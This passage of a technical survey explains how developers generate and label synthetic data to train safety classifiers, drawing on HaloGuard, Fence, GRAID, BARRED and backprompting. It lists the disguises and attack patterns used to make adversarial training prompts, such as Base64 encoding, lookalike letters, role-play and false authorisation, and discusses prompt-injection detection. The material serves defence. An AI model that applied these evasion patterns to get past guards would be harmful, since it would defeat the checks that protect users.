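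The team tried this on 39,100 support tickets in 15 classes, allowing one hour of GPU time per search. Rare classes gained the most. In the smallest class, which had 180 tickets, two of the methods raised recall from 33% to 44%. Judging from the reported changes, that is only five more tickets classified correctly, 20 instead of 15, out of about 45 in the test set. Overall F1 improved by less than one point at best.

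Generating examples for one class sometimes lowered performance on others. When the simplest search was set to improve recall, recall on one small class fell in all 14 runs that targeted a different class. A safety developer who adds self-harm examples, for example, should check that the classifier has not become worse at detecting harassment.

No search method was consistently best. The main experiments also lack the most useful control, which is to try the same number of random seed sets and keep the best. Even if all seed sets were equally good, the best of many attempts would look better than average by chance.

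### Using synthetic texts to choose real ones

Synthetic texts can also help a developer decide which real texts to label. Wagner, Behrendt and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data for Stance Detection*, did this with German comments on political questions, which a BERT classifier had to label as for or against. It works as follows:

1. For each question, a language model writes equal numbers of comments on both sides, 200 to 1,000 in all.
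2. For each real comment, find the nearest synthetic ones by embedding. With 200 synthetic comments, the method uses the nearest 100.
3. Count how many of these are in favour. A real comment with 52 neighbours in favour is ambiguous, while one with 90 is probably in favour too.
4. Have a person label the most ambiguous real comments, and train the classifier on these together with the synthetic ones.

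The synthetic comments avoid the cold start because they come with labels. Averaged over ten questions, the classifier's F1 was 0.693 before it had any examples on the question, 0.723 after training on 1,000 synthetic comments per question, and 0.754 when the team added the chosen real comments.

With a quarter of the real labels, this approach beat a classifier trained on all of them. But that classifier had no synthetic comments, so some of the gain came from generation rather than selection. Compared with random choice, which is a more informative test, choosing ambiguous comments worked better with the smaller synthetic sets but worse with 1,000 synthetic comments. Wagner and colleagues think this is because random picks also include unusual comments, which become useful once the synthetic set has made the classifier more stable. The pools had only 63 to 300 comments per question, so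 a quarter of the labels is about 16 to 75.

On the health forum, a developer could generate posts that break the policy and posts that don't, then label the real posts that fall between the two groups. This would probably miss the injections advertised as garden supplies, unless some of the generated posts used that disguise.

### When selection is worth its cost

Suppose a developer plans to label 300 carefully chosen seeds, and random choice would need 33–100% more, as in the mathematics experiments. At Hakimi and colleagues' price of 8.3 cents per label, the extra 100 to 300 labels would cost $8 to $25, less than the cost of the engineering time needed to set up a complicated selection rule. If several specialists have to review each post at a total cost of $5, the extra labels would cost $500 to $1,500, and careful selection could easily save more than it costs.

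This calculation only makes sense if random picks contain enough violations. When violations are rare, seeds have to be selected somehow, even if only by a keyword search or an existing guard's scores. The useful comparison is then between choosing at random from the posts found this way and using a more elaborate rule. Silcock and Löwe's results suggest that every later seed may resemble what the first search found, so some of the budget should go to texts unlike those already labelled.

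For most developers, a reasonable default is to remove near-duplicates, take a few uncertain posts from each cluster and pick some of the seeds at random. This takes little extra work once the embeddings exist. These studies don't provide strong enough evidence to justify using a large model to judge every candidate, or retraining the classifier for every possible seed set.

A pilot can show whether a rule helps on the developer's own data:

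1. Draw three random sets of 100 seeds, and use the rule to choose three more from different starting labels.
2. Generate the same number of variations from each seed, with the same prompt and the same checks.
3. Train the same classifier on each set several times, changing only the random seed.
4. Compare recall in every category, and the false-positive rate, on separate real texts.

If the difference between the rule and random choice is no larger than the differences among the three random sets, the pilot gives no good reason to use the rule. The pilot needs up to 600 labels, but all of them can go into the final training set. A developer who already has a labelled dataset can hide the labels and reveal only those for the examples the rule selects, as Hakimi and colleagues did, so the pilot needs no new training labels.

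Building a large enough test set may be the harder part. If the classifier catches about 60% of violations in a category, the standard error of that figure is 9 percentage points with 30 test violations and 3.5 points with 200. A pilot with 30 test violations per category could detect a very large gain, but not a 4-point gain like the one from clustering on Reddit.

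## Turning a seed into new labelled examples

Once a developer has chosen the seeds, a generator writes new texts from them. The more a new text differs from its seed, the more it can teach the classifier, but the riskier it is to assume the seed's label still applies. The seed in the table is a post from the health forum, "Spare painkillers, message me for prices", which breaks the rule against selling prescription drugs. The results are invented.

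| Method | What stays the same | Possible result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Everything except the format | "SPARE PA1NKILLERS, message me 4 prices" | Violation |
| Paraphrase | Meaning | "Got extra pain pills, ask me what they cost" | Violation |
| New setting or voice | Intent | "Clinic gave my dad too many morphine patches. £10 each, collection only" | Violation |
| Changed intent | Topic and vocabulary | "Someone messaged me prices for spare painkillers. Where do I report it?" | Permitted |
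| Generation near the seed's embedding | Roughly the same content | "Any spare painkillers? Message me your price" | Depends on whether the policy covers buying |

### Disguises and paraphrases

Ordinary code can make the safest changes to a seed, without a language model. The pipeline behind *HaloGuard 1.0* uses it to rewrite a prompt in Base64 (a way of encoding text as letters and digits), wrap it in JSON or markdown, swap letters for lookalikes or change the capitals. None of this alters what the prompt asks for, so the label still applies. About 210,000 records in the source pool are disguised in these ways. The developers only want the classifier to be trained on common disguises, and don't expect it to decode arbitrary ciphers.

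A language model can make larger changes while keeping the request intact. HaloGuard's generator rewrites prompts using more than 60 patterns that attackers often use, such as role-play, a false claim of authorisation, or a request split into pieces. About 74,000 records have one of these patterns, and about 26,000 combine a pattern with a disguise.

Paraphrases give the classifier new wording but no new content, so a hundred paraphrases of the painkiller post would teach it nothing about injections. Even a paraphrase can show label drift, where a variation no longer fits its seed's label. "I have extra painkillers if anyone needs them" is close to the original, but it doesn't mention prices, so it could be an offer to give them away.

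### Backprompting: the same content in a chatbot's voice

A guard that checks a chatbot's replies has to classify text written by a language model, while most public datasets consist of text written by people. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, describe how IBM closed this gap for a classifier that detects health advice:

1. Take a text from an existing dataset, such as a sentence from a medical paper.
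2. Ask a language model what question a user would have asked to get that text.
3. Give the model the question alone, and keep its answer as the new example.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct performed both steps. One seed was a sentence recommending that HIV specialists in Georgia prioritise certain interventions. The model turned it into a question about what those specialists should prioritise, then answered it with an introduction and a numbered list, much as a chatbot would.

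The question contains little of the seed, so the answer can differ greatly from the seed. In two of the three published examples, the question isn't about the seed's subject. For example, a sentence about monitoring drug-resistant bacteria became a question about the benefits of oral chemotherapy programmes.

A seed's label often doesn't fit the answer generated from it. One dataset supplied 2,747 seeds that gave health advice, but only 18% of the answers generated from them did. For 3,400 such seeds from another dataset, the figure was 54%. Copying the seeds' labels would have mislabelled about 62% of all these answers, so the team labelled the answers afresh, and people checked a small sample.

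Cheng and colleagues argue that some drift is useful because it exposes the classifier to a wider range of chatbot text. Their results on real traffic are consistent with this. They trained one version of a 400-million-parameter classifier on the original datasets and another on the generated answers. On 5,000 texts from IBM's production data, the false-positive rate was 3.9% with the originals and 2.5% with the generated answers, or about 70 fewer false alarms. On a public test of 402 texts, accuracy was almost the same (81.3% and 82.1%). Only 8 of the production texts contained health advice, too few to tell whether the generated answers helped the classifier catch more of it.

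### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is a harmful text and a harmless one that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. HaloGuard's developers generate a harmless twin for every harmful subcategory in their constitution. They took the idea from research on other kinds of text classification, in which people made small edits to a text to change its label. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton found in 2020 that classifiers trained on the original texts failed on the edited ones, and vice versa. HaloGuard's twins, which are not minimal edits, are each meant to be a message that a real user might send.

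A twin gets its harmless purpose from one of nine angles: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological. The invented examples below are from the arson category and use the harmful request "Which flammable liquid should I use to burn down my neighbour's shed?"

| Angle | Harmless twin |
|---|---|
| Forensic | "How do investigators tell whether someone used a flammable liquid to burn down a shed?" |
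| Legal | "Is the sentence for burning down a neighbour's shed longer if the person used a flammable liquid?" |
| Statistical | "What share of deliberate shed fires involve a flammable liquid?" |
| Historical | "When did fire brigades start testing burnt buildings for flammable liquids?" |

The procedure for making a pair is as follows:

1. The constitution's entry for the twin names a topic and four to six real laws, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents. It also forbids any practical detail that would help someone commit the harm.
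2. A check with web search confirms that these references exist. During development it corrected errors in about 3% of them.
3. The generator receives a real prompt as a model for the style, and writes the harmful text and its twin in a single call.
4. The pipeline links the two records with an identifier. If a subcategory has no twin, the software reports an error and the dataset does not build.

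The source pool contains about 156,000 twins. Twins and other harmless prompts close to a forbidden topic make up 48% of the finished corpus, while harmful prompts make up 35% and ordinary harmless ones 17%. The range of permitted requests is narrow for chemical weapons and much wider for drugs or fraud.

### Why pairs make keywords unreliable

Suppose a training set has 100 requests for help with arson, 80 of which contain the word "accelerant", and 1,000 ordinary harmless prompts, 2 of which contain it. A classifier that flags every text with "accelerant" would catch 80% of the arson requests and flag only 0.2% of the harmless prompts. Its precision would be 98%, so training would do little to make it learn anything subtler. After deployment, it would flag fire investigators' harmless questions about accelerants.

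If each request gets one harmless twin that keeps the word wherever the original has it, the same rule flags 82 harmless texts along with the 80 harmful ones, and its precision falls to 49%. The word still shows that a text is about fire, but the classifier has to use the rest of the sentence to tell the arsonist from the investigator.

Pairs can also create new shortcuts. If words like "investigator" and "sentence" appear only in the harmless twins, the classifier may learn to treat them as signs that a text is safe, and an attacker could get past it by claiming to investigate fires. HaloGuard tries to prevent this by including false claims of authority, research pretexts and role-play in both harmful and harmless examples. It also instructs the generator not to treat an arsonist's request as harmless just because it is set in a novel or in the past.

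*SingGuard-NSFA* also pairs risky texts with harmless ones that resemble them on the surface. The argument for such pairs is convincing, but neither project has published a comparison with a classifier trained without them. HaloGuard's smaller model scored an F1 of 83.5 on ToxicChat, compared with 75.6 for the best competing guard, and its developers credit the pairs and other near-boundary data for results like this. But the competing guards also differ in their policies, base models and amount of data, so the difference in scores doesn't show how much the pairs contributed.

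### Fence: making harmful texts from harmless ones

A company with a working chatbot often has plenty of harmless messages and almost no violations, which is the opposite of the problem that twins solve. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes a JPMorganChase system that starts from harmless messages and writes violations to match. The bank already uses Fence in tools for employees and customers, according to a company post, *Strengthening LLM guardrails with synthetic data generation* (2026).

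Fence borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them. Here both are language models, and the only thing that changes is the generator's prompt:

1. The generator receives some real harmless queries and a written rule. It either alters a query so that it breaks the rule or writes a new violation in a similar style.
2. A second model, the discriminator, receives one real query and one synthetic one. It decides which is which and gives its reasons.
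3. The system summarises the reasons into features that gave synthetic texts away and features that made them pass as real.
4. A third model, the optimizer, rewrites the generator's prompt to produce fewer of the first kind of feature and more of the second.
5. The cycle repeats until the optimizer finds little left to improve or reaches a set number of rounds.

The team tested Fence on two of the bank's applications. One was a search engine for financial reports, where the classifier had to detect prompt injection, an attempt to override the application's instructions. The other was a chatbot that answers questions about cash management, where the classifier had to detect off-topic questions. The training sets were small, with 500 real harmless queries and 500 synthetic violations for the first task and 250 of each for the second. The test sets contained only real queries that people had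 labelled.

The table compares a 1-billion-parameter classifier trained on Fence's data with the same model trained on violations from a single pass of the generator. The column for a classifier that never flags anything is based on the mix of violating and non-violating examples in the test sets.

| Task | Never flagging | Single pass | Full Fence loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (467 safe, 114 unsafe): macro F1 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
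| Prompt injection: accuracy | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| Off-topic (154 safe, 46 unsafe): macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Off-topic: accuracy | 77% | 73% | 76% |

The loop helped on both tasks. For prompt injection, it raised accuracy by 3 points, which is about 17 more queries classified correctly. The gain in macro F1 on off-topic questions was larger, but it started from a low baseline, because the classifier trained on single-pass data was hardly better than one that never flags. Even with the full loop, the classifier caught some off-topic questions but got slightly fewer questions right overall than it would have by letting everything through.

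The discriminator and the classifier can both confuse harmful text with artificial text, because in this design every synthetic text is harmful and every real one is harmless. When Lakara and colleagues let the system improve the discriminator's prompt as well, it soon became an instruction to pick the harmful text instead of the artificial one, so they kept that prompt fixed. The classifier could make the reverse mistake and learn to recognise generated text instead of violations. Fence's loop removes some of the signs of generated text that it could learn. Having the same generator also write harmless queries would address the problem directly, since artificial phrasing would then appear under both labels.

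### GRAID: generating around a seed in embedding space

The methods described so far use written instructions to tell the generator what to change. *GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system from Capital One that also gives the generator a position in embedding space.

The first stage represents a seed by a target vector t, the sum of the embeddings of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Rad and colleagues modified Llama 3.1 8B to accept this vector in front of an ordinary prompt that names the class, and trained it to reconstruct the original text. The training loss is

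L = cross-entropy + α × Σ wᵢ‖t − eᵢ‖, with wᵢ = exp(−‖t − eᵢ‖) / Σ exp(−‖t − eⱼ‖),

where eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token in the output and the sums run over all output tokens. The cross-entropy term rewards the model for reproducing the text, and the other term penalises distance from the target. The team tried six values of α and chose 3.

The weights wᵢ make the nearest tokens count most. For example, if an output has two tokens at distances 2 and 3 from the target, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the penalty before multiplying by α is 2.27 instead of the plain average of 2.5. When the team instead compared the target with the average of all the output's tokens, the model tended to write very short texts.

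The model cannot recover the seed exactly, because adding up the embeddings discards the order of the words. "I am selling tablets, not giving them away" and "I am giving them away, not selling tablets" contain the same words, so they have practically the same sum. This loss of information leads the model to produce new wording. The vector also may not preserve the label, so the prompt has to name the class.

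Since each target is the vector of an existing text, this stage produces new examples near the seeds. The same generator could in principle target a point halfway between two seeds, which might help fill gaps in the data, but a point between a violation and a harmless post would have no obvious label.

The second stage, which Rad and colleagues call reflection, uses two models in a loop:

1. A generator rewrites a text according to a list of permitted transformations.
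2. An embedding model measures the similarity between the rewrite and the original. If they are too similar, the rewrite fails.
3. An evaluator model checks that the rewrite still belongs in the same class and that it carries out at least one transformation.
4. If the rewrite fails any check, the generator receives the reason and an instruction for fixing it, and tries again, up to a set number of times.

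The more a new example differs from its seed, the more likely it is to pass the similarity check, but the less likely it is to stay in the same class. For the painkiller post, "Spare painkillers, message me for the price" would fail because it is too close to the original. "Which painkillers are best for a bad back?" is different enough but isn't a violation. "Cleared out Gran's cabinet, £5 a strip" should pass both checks.

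To test GRAID, Rad and colleagues merged the labels of two public safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuard, into four harmful categories. They trained classifiers on the original data, then on the original data plus the first stage's output, and then on everything. They report that adding GRAID's texts significantly improved the classifiers. Each training set contains the previous one, so the improvement includes the benefit of having more examples. A fairer test of the geometry would compare GRAID's texts with the same number of plain paraphrases.

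### Repetition across batches

A generator usually starts each request with no record of what it wrote before, so it repeats ideas. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured this by sending GPT-5-mini the same request for five ideas 200 times. In the last 50 batches, 4% of packaging concepts, 8% of creative writing prompts and 34% of exam questions were near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.85) of ideas from the first 50. Generating examples for one narrow rule in a safety policy is probably more like generating exam questions, because there are only so many obvious ways to break the rule.

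The simplest way to avoid near-duplicates is to store the embedding of every accepted text and reject any new one that is too similar. This necessarily reduced measured duplicates to zero, because the filter and the measurement used the same threshold. The share of candidates rejected is more informative. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the filter rejected 30% of candidates, but only 11% when the prompt also listed recent ideas, overused themes and neglected categories. After 200 batches, the texts from the full system formed 17 or 18 clusters in each of three runs, while those from plain prompting formed 2, 14 and 17. The full system cost about 50 cents per 1,000 candidates.

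The full system also discards an idea if the generator rates another model as likely to produce it. This makes sense for packaging concepts but is doubtful for a safety classifier. Real violations are often obvious, so a training set without obvious examples would omit much of what the classifier has to catch.

An even easier way to get varied examples is to ask for several in one request, because the generator can then avoid repeating what it has just written. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, tested this on four software-requirement classification tasks. They asked GPT-4.1-nano for either one or 20 examples at a time and trained BERT on 500 examples per class. With 20 at a time, the examples repeated fewer phrases, and F1 on real requirements rose by 6 to 44 points. The prompt templates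 also differed, which may explain part of the gain, but the method needs only a twentieth of the requests, so it is worth trying on cost alone.

Making the examples more varied can help or hurt a classifier. El-Hajjami and Salinesi also had a model repeatedly rewrite the prompt to make the examples in each batch as dissimilar as possible. F1 rose by 32.5 points on one task and 1.9 on another, but fell by 4.5 and 7.8 on the other two. A prompt optimised only for dissimilarity can produce unusual texts that don't help a classifier tell the classes apart.

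Strict filtering can also leave too little data. On Lingo and Chhajer's exam questions, a similarity threshold of 0.85 left 54 training examples in the categories they tested, and the resulting classifier had an F1 of 12.7%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 left 164 examples and raised the F1 to 44.9%. For a dataset with counterfactual pairs, the filter should compare only texts with the same label, as *SingGuard-NSFA* does. Otherwise, it will delete the twins because they resemble the violations, as they are meant to.

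### Text that is too clean or too long

Language models tend to write complete, correctly spelled sentences that state their purpose, while real users often write fragments. A classifier trained only on the models' sentences may miss a message like "painkillers spare dm". In one of GRAID's comparisons on BeaverTails, the average sentence length also rose from 14.5 in the original texts to 25.9 in the generated ones, and the reading level rose from about the third grade of US schooling to the ninth. Rad and colleagues count both as improvements, but if users write short messages, both changes move the training data further from real traffic.

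HaloGuard's main remedy is style anchoring, the imitation of real prompts described earlier. Both texts in a pair imitate the same real prompt, so a clumsy or informal style does not reveal the label. The developers found that outputs tended to be about one length category longer than requested, so they ask for shorter texts than they want and keep very short prompts from being expanded. Another model rewrites some of the texts to sound more human.

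Translation can undo this work, because models often turn slang into formal prose. HaloGuard's translation prompt therefore tells the model to name the original's tone before translating, and not to complete or improve the text. The developers have not published measurements of the effect of any of these steps on its own. Fence's comparison with single-pass generation is better evidence that realism matters, although Fence's loop may have changed other qualities of the texts too.

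### Refusals and broken output

A generator with safety training sometimes refuses to write a harmful text. If the pipeline saves "I can't help with that" as a violation, the classifier may learn to flag refusals, which would be especially damaging if its job is to check a model's replies. Anthropic and ServiceNow reduced the problem by using generators that lacked the usual training to refuse.

Searching for stock phrases catches most refusals in English but not in other languages. HaloGuard discovered this when a Swahili refusal ended up in its data with a harmless label. It now compares the embedding of each translation with those of 16 typical refusals in several languages, and discards the translation if the similarity exceeds 0.72. In its tests, refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine content between 0.40 and 0.61, so the threshold leaves a margin on both sides.

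Filtering out refusals unbalances the data unless the developer generates replacements. Models refuse to translate harmful prompts far more often than harmless ones, so the filter typically removed 5–20% of the harmful examples in each language.

Some outputs are broken. One model's Yoruba translations, for example, often repeated the same words over and over. HaloGuard discards a translation of eight words or more if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct or if any two-word phrase occurs at least four times. In a pilot with five languages, this filter caught every observed broken text and removed no good ones in Tamil, Czech or Greek. SingGuard-NSFA also removes texts in which the generator only repeated its instructions.

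### Styles and languages on only one side

A classifier can learn to treat any feature that appears mostly in harmful examples as a sign of harm. If only the violations have role-play, code blocks or spelling mistakes, it may flag every text that has them. To avoid this, developers can apply each disguise and style to harmless texts as well. Before training, they can also count the examples of each style, length and language under each label and look for large differences.

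HaloGuard's most serious case was the bias against non-Latin scripts described earlier. To correct it, the developers added harmless translations, but at one point they added so many that these made up about two-thirds of the pool, and the classifier began to miss harmful prompts in English. They then capped the number of examples per subcategory in each non-English language, which reduced the share to 45%.

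The fix seems to have worked for some scripts. HaloGuard's smaller model has a false-positive rate of 22.1% for English, 22.5% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and 22.9% for languages in Arabic script, so a non-Latin script by itself no longer appears to raise the risk of a false alarm by much. (The paper compares these rates with 4.3% for English, but that figure is the average from a different set of benchmarks.)

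That leaves the rates of more than 60% for Indic and Southeast Asian languages unexplained. The Indic data has the largest share of near-boundary harmless prompts of any language group, at 55%, so a lack of them can't be the reason. Poor translation is one possible cause, because HaloGuard's pipeline checks whether harmful prompts keep their meaning in translation but doesn't check harmless ones.

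## Checking labels and spending human effort

Every generated text has an intended label, the one specified in the generator's instructions. Developers can train on these labels without any further labelling, but many of them are wrong. People can correct them, but paying someone to read every text would bring back the expense that developers generate data to avoid. Most pipelines therefore use models to check most of the texts and have people read only a selected few.

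### Why the intended label is often wrong

Variations drift away from their seeds. Only 18% of the answers that IBM's team generated from one set of health-advice seeds gave health advice. Generators also tend to write milder texts than instructed. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write short monologues about 34 identity groups, requesting positive views in half the prompts and negative views in the other half. Six automatic judges labelled the 791,283 usable texts, and only 13.9% counted as hate speech. The share ranged from 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 18.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

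If the two halves were still the same size after refusals, at most 28% of the negative monologues were hateful, so a developer who had labelled them all as hateful would have been wrong at least 72% of the time. This doesn't mean the models failed at their task, since a negative view isn't necessarily hate speech.

Some softened outputs are disguised refusals. After removing outputs with obvious refusal phrases, Zhang and colleagues found that another 8.6% added disclaimers, commented on being a language model or discussed hate speech in the abstract. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that models are less likely to write some kinds of harmful content than others, so discarding the failures leaves particular categories short of examples.

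Boundary examples are deliberately hard to label, and generators often write ones that don't fit the label they were asked for. One of the rules Mazza and Levi used for BARRED forbids a customer-service bot from revealing the location of individual employees. They asked for a harmless conversation containing coordinates unrelated to any employee, but the generator wrote one in which the bot gives the coordinates of three named technicians.

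Even a correct label doesn't make a text useful. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had models write toxic versions of neutral sentences, then used the pairs to train a small model to make toxic text polite. Every generated set produced a worse model than human-written toxic text did. One generator, Qwen3-32B, used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. All those sentences could pass a label check, because a check that reads one text at a time can't notice repetition across the whole set. (Vocabulary isn't the full explanation. One generated set had almost as many different insults as the human data, 386 against 390, and still gave one of the worst results.)

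### BARRED's debate

BARRED checks each label by having language models argue about it:

1. The generator writes a text to fit a given label, along with its reasons for thinking the label correct.
2. An advocate argues for that label and never changes its position.
3. Two judges label the text independently. One has instructions to be lenient and catch as many cases as possible, and the other to apply the rule strictly.
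4. If anyone disagrees, each judge reads the other arguments and labels the text again.
5. The text passes if both judges choose the intended label in either round.
6. If it fails, the generator receives the objections and rewrites the text for the same label. The new version goes through its own debate, and the system discards the text after a set number of failures.

In the conversation about the technicians, both judges rejected the "harmless" label in both rounds. In the rewritten version, the bot refuses to locate individual staff and gives the coordinates of two service centres instead. Rewriting the conversation was much better than discarding it or correcting its label, because the classifier now gets a harmless conversation full of coordinates.

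The debate can also make a good boundary example too easy. In the betting conversation, the user asks three questions about adding or removing bets, and the intended label was that they are not versions of the same message. The judges disagreed in the first round, then both switched sides and disagreed again. In the rewritten conversation, one of the three questions is about cashing out early, which makes the label easy to defend but the conversation a weaker test of the rule. A developer who relies on debate should compare some texts before and after rewriting to see how many hard cases are still hard.

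Mazza and Levi recorded 1,350 debates while generating data on plans written by AI agents. If that run produced the usual 1,000 examples, about 350 debates (26%) ended in rejection.

They also trained a classifier on data checked in three different ways. In self-review, a single model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own text.

| Check on the training data | Accuracy on human-labelled test | Accuracy on synthetic test |
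|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| None | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Self-review | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The paper does not name the task behind these figures. The scores with debate are closest to those of its 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on health advice (0.85 and 0.98), although that model's scores on employee locations (0.85 and 0.97) are almost as close. If the task was health advice, the human-labelled test had 200 texts. The model trained on data checked by debate classified about 54 more of them correctly than the model trained on unchecked data, which is far too large a difference to be chance. The Qwen model scored 0.60 on that test before any training, so training on the unchecked data would not have improved its score.

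Self-review did slightly worse than no check. Mazza and Levi suggest that a model with no opponent reinforces its first judgement. But the difference would be only 10 texts out of 200, which could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that self-review didn't help.

The experiment doesn't show that the arguing itself matters. BARRED combines independent judges, a second round and rewriting, and any of the three might account for most of the gain. A useful comparison would be a version that uses less compute, in which two judges vote once and the system drops any text they reject.

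GPT-5-mini acted as generator, advocate and both judges, so if it misreads the policy, it is likely to make the same mistake in all four roles. On its own, it labelled only 73% of the human-labelled health texts correctly, so such mistakes are probably common on that task. Using a different model for at least one judge would reduce the risk.

### HaloGuard's quality gates

*HaloGuard 1.0* lists six gates, each aimed at errors that would otherwise enter the data without causing any visible failure.

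| Gate | What it does | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Label check | Compares the label with the text and its category in the constitution | Catching harmful prompts with a harmless label, and the reverse |
| Practical-detail check | Rejects or rewrites harmless prompts that have drifted into usable instructions | Stopping the classifier from learning that dangerous detail is safe |
| Refusal filters | Remove refusals and disclaimers each time the pipeline saves a text | Keeping "I can't help with that" out of the harmful examples |
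| Minimum-content filters | Drop empty, malformed or nearly meaningless prompts | Removing texts that can't support any label |
| Rewriting judge | Compares each prompt with the constitution and rewrites it if it has drifted | Fixing label drift without leaving a gap in the subcategory |
| Audit | Keeps rejected and rewritten prompts, and flags labels that a model can't justify in writing | Finding repeated faults and errors that the other gates missed |

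The practical-detail check matters most for counterfactual twins. A harmless question about how investigators detect arson has to stay close to the harmful request, and a generator can easily add too much practical detail when making it realistic. If the question is too vague, it is harmless but no longer helps the classifier learn where the boundary lies.

The audit can also reveal problems with the constitution. When an entry keeps producing supposedly harmless prompts that contain harmful detail, the developers take this as a sign that the entry or its generation prompt needs rewriting, because deleting the bad prompts wouldn't fix the cause.

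HaloGuard's developers have not compared classifiers trained with and without the gates, so each gate's contribution is unknown. The rewriting judge also can't decode Base64 and similar disguises, so it skips batches that contain them. The disguised texts therefore depend on the pipeline having checked the originals first.

Translation needs an additional check, because a model may turn a harmful request into something milder that still carries the harmful label. HaloGuard has a second model compare each harmful translation with the English and reject it if the request has become softer, vaguer or shorter. This worked badly in languages in which the checking model was weak. In an Amharic pilot it rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations, although manual review and the refusal detector found them accurate. The developers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Without the manual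 review, they could have lost nearly all their harmful Amharic examples and blamed the translator. Any automatic checker needs a similar trial in every language it will handle, using a few dozen texts whose labels people already know.

### Votes by several models

A simpler alternative to debate is to have several models label each text and count the votes. Zhang and colleagues used four general language models and two moderation tools. They set the number of votes required by testing all six on 14,385 posts that people had already labelled as hateful or normal.

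| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge by F1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 71.8% | 95.1% | 81.8% |
| At least 3 of 6 votes | 67.8% | 95.9% | 79.4% |
| At least 4 of 6 | 74.2% | 91.8% | 82.1% |
| At least 5 of 6 | 81.8% | 79.1% | 80.4% |
| All 6 | 85.2% | 30.7% | 45.1% |

They chose a threshold of four votes because it gave the best F1, but it beat the best single judge by only 0.3 points, and they chose it on the same posts they used to measure F1. Six judges cost several times as much as one for almost no gain in F1. The votes are more useful as a measure of confidence. A developer could keep texts with five or six votes as violations and those with none or one as harmless, and send the rest to human reviewers.

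To check the result, three people labelled each of 400 generated texts. The six-judge label matched the human majority on 87.0% of them. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for Chinese, reports a similar match of 86.4% between its jury of models and human consensus. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, most of the errors were on texts that people disagreed about. When all three people agreed, the judges matched them on 276 of 281 texts (98.2%). On the other 119, the judges matched the majority only 72 times (61%), which isn't much better than tossing a coin. Models can therefore take over the easy labels, but developers most need help with the disputed texts.

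When a text already has a label from another source, a single model can provide a second opinion. *DT-Guard* (2026) collected 1.9 million texts from existing sources and relabelled them with a model. It kept a text directly if the new safety label matched the old one, and used repeated voting and expert verification to settle the labels that remained in doubt. The same approach would work for generated texts, with the intended label in place of the old one. It can't catch a text that both sources label wrongly, so some matches need checking too.

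### Human labels for selected synthetic texts

*ShieldGemma*, from July 2024, is an early example of having people label only a selected part of a synthetic dataset. The paper acknowledges that the generator might not write the requested violations, and it leaves the final label to people. Having three people rate all 134,000 texts would have taken 402,000 ratings. Using Cluster-Margin to select 15,000 texts reduced this to 45,000.

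Besides the uncertain texts, the developers kept 10% of the texts the scoring model was confident about, in case it was wrong. This takes little effort and guards against the main weakness of uncertainty sampling. In the 4,500 texts set aside for testing, the raters found 2,671 (59%) harmless. Some of those were meant to be harmless, so 59% isn't an error rate, but a set built around harmful topics can still be mostly harmless.

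After the raters had finished, the developers used a model to make more labelled examples from the rated texts. The model swapped identity terms, such as one nationality for another, and each new text kept the original label. People then removed the bad texts. Copying a label is fairly safe here because the change is small and the policy is supposed to treat the groups alike.

IBM's team used far fewer human labels. After generating answers by backprompting, Cheng and colleagues labelled them as follows:

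1. A classifier trained on the seed datasets predicts a label for each answer and splits the answers by predicted label.
2. Within each group, k-means clusters the answers by the classifier's own embeddings.
3. A person labels only the answer at the centre of each cluster.
4. Every other answer in the cluster gets the same label.

With 20 clusters for each of three seed datasets, 60 human labels would cover 16,072 answers, or one label for every 268. The team checked two random answers from each cluster and found that the labels were right for 87.5%, 90% and 100% of those checked in the three datasets. This implies 40 checks per dataset, so 87.5% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 74% to 95%.

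The average may also hide a high error rate among the positive labels. All five errors in the weakest dataset were answers wrongly labelled as health advice. Only 496 of its 2,747 answers had that label, which is about four clusters of average size. If there were four, only eight of the checked answers came from them, and five of those eight were wrongly labelled. The clusters varied in size, so the true error rate among the positive labels could be much lower. But a developer who spreads labels this way should check the positive labels separately, because many easy harmless texts can make overall accuracy look good.

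Centre labelling assumes that every text in a cluster should get the same label. That is reasonable for the third dataset, which consisted of general suggestions with no health content and had no errors in its spot check. The assumption is bad for counterfactual pairs, because a violation and its harmless counterpart could share a cluster, and one of them would get the wrong label. The centre is also the most typical text in the cluster, so the labeller rarely sees a borderline example.

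Google had already used a version of this method with a language model in place of the human reviewer. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes clustering real ads, having the model review one from each cluster, and applying its decision to the others. Near-identical ads are common, so it is safer to assume that one decision fits a whole cluster of ads than a cluster of generated texts that a developer has deliberately varied.

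### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label texts at random will sometimes agree, and when violations are rare they will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of texts on which the two agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means that they disagree more often than chance would predict.

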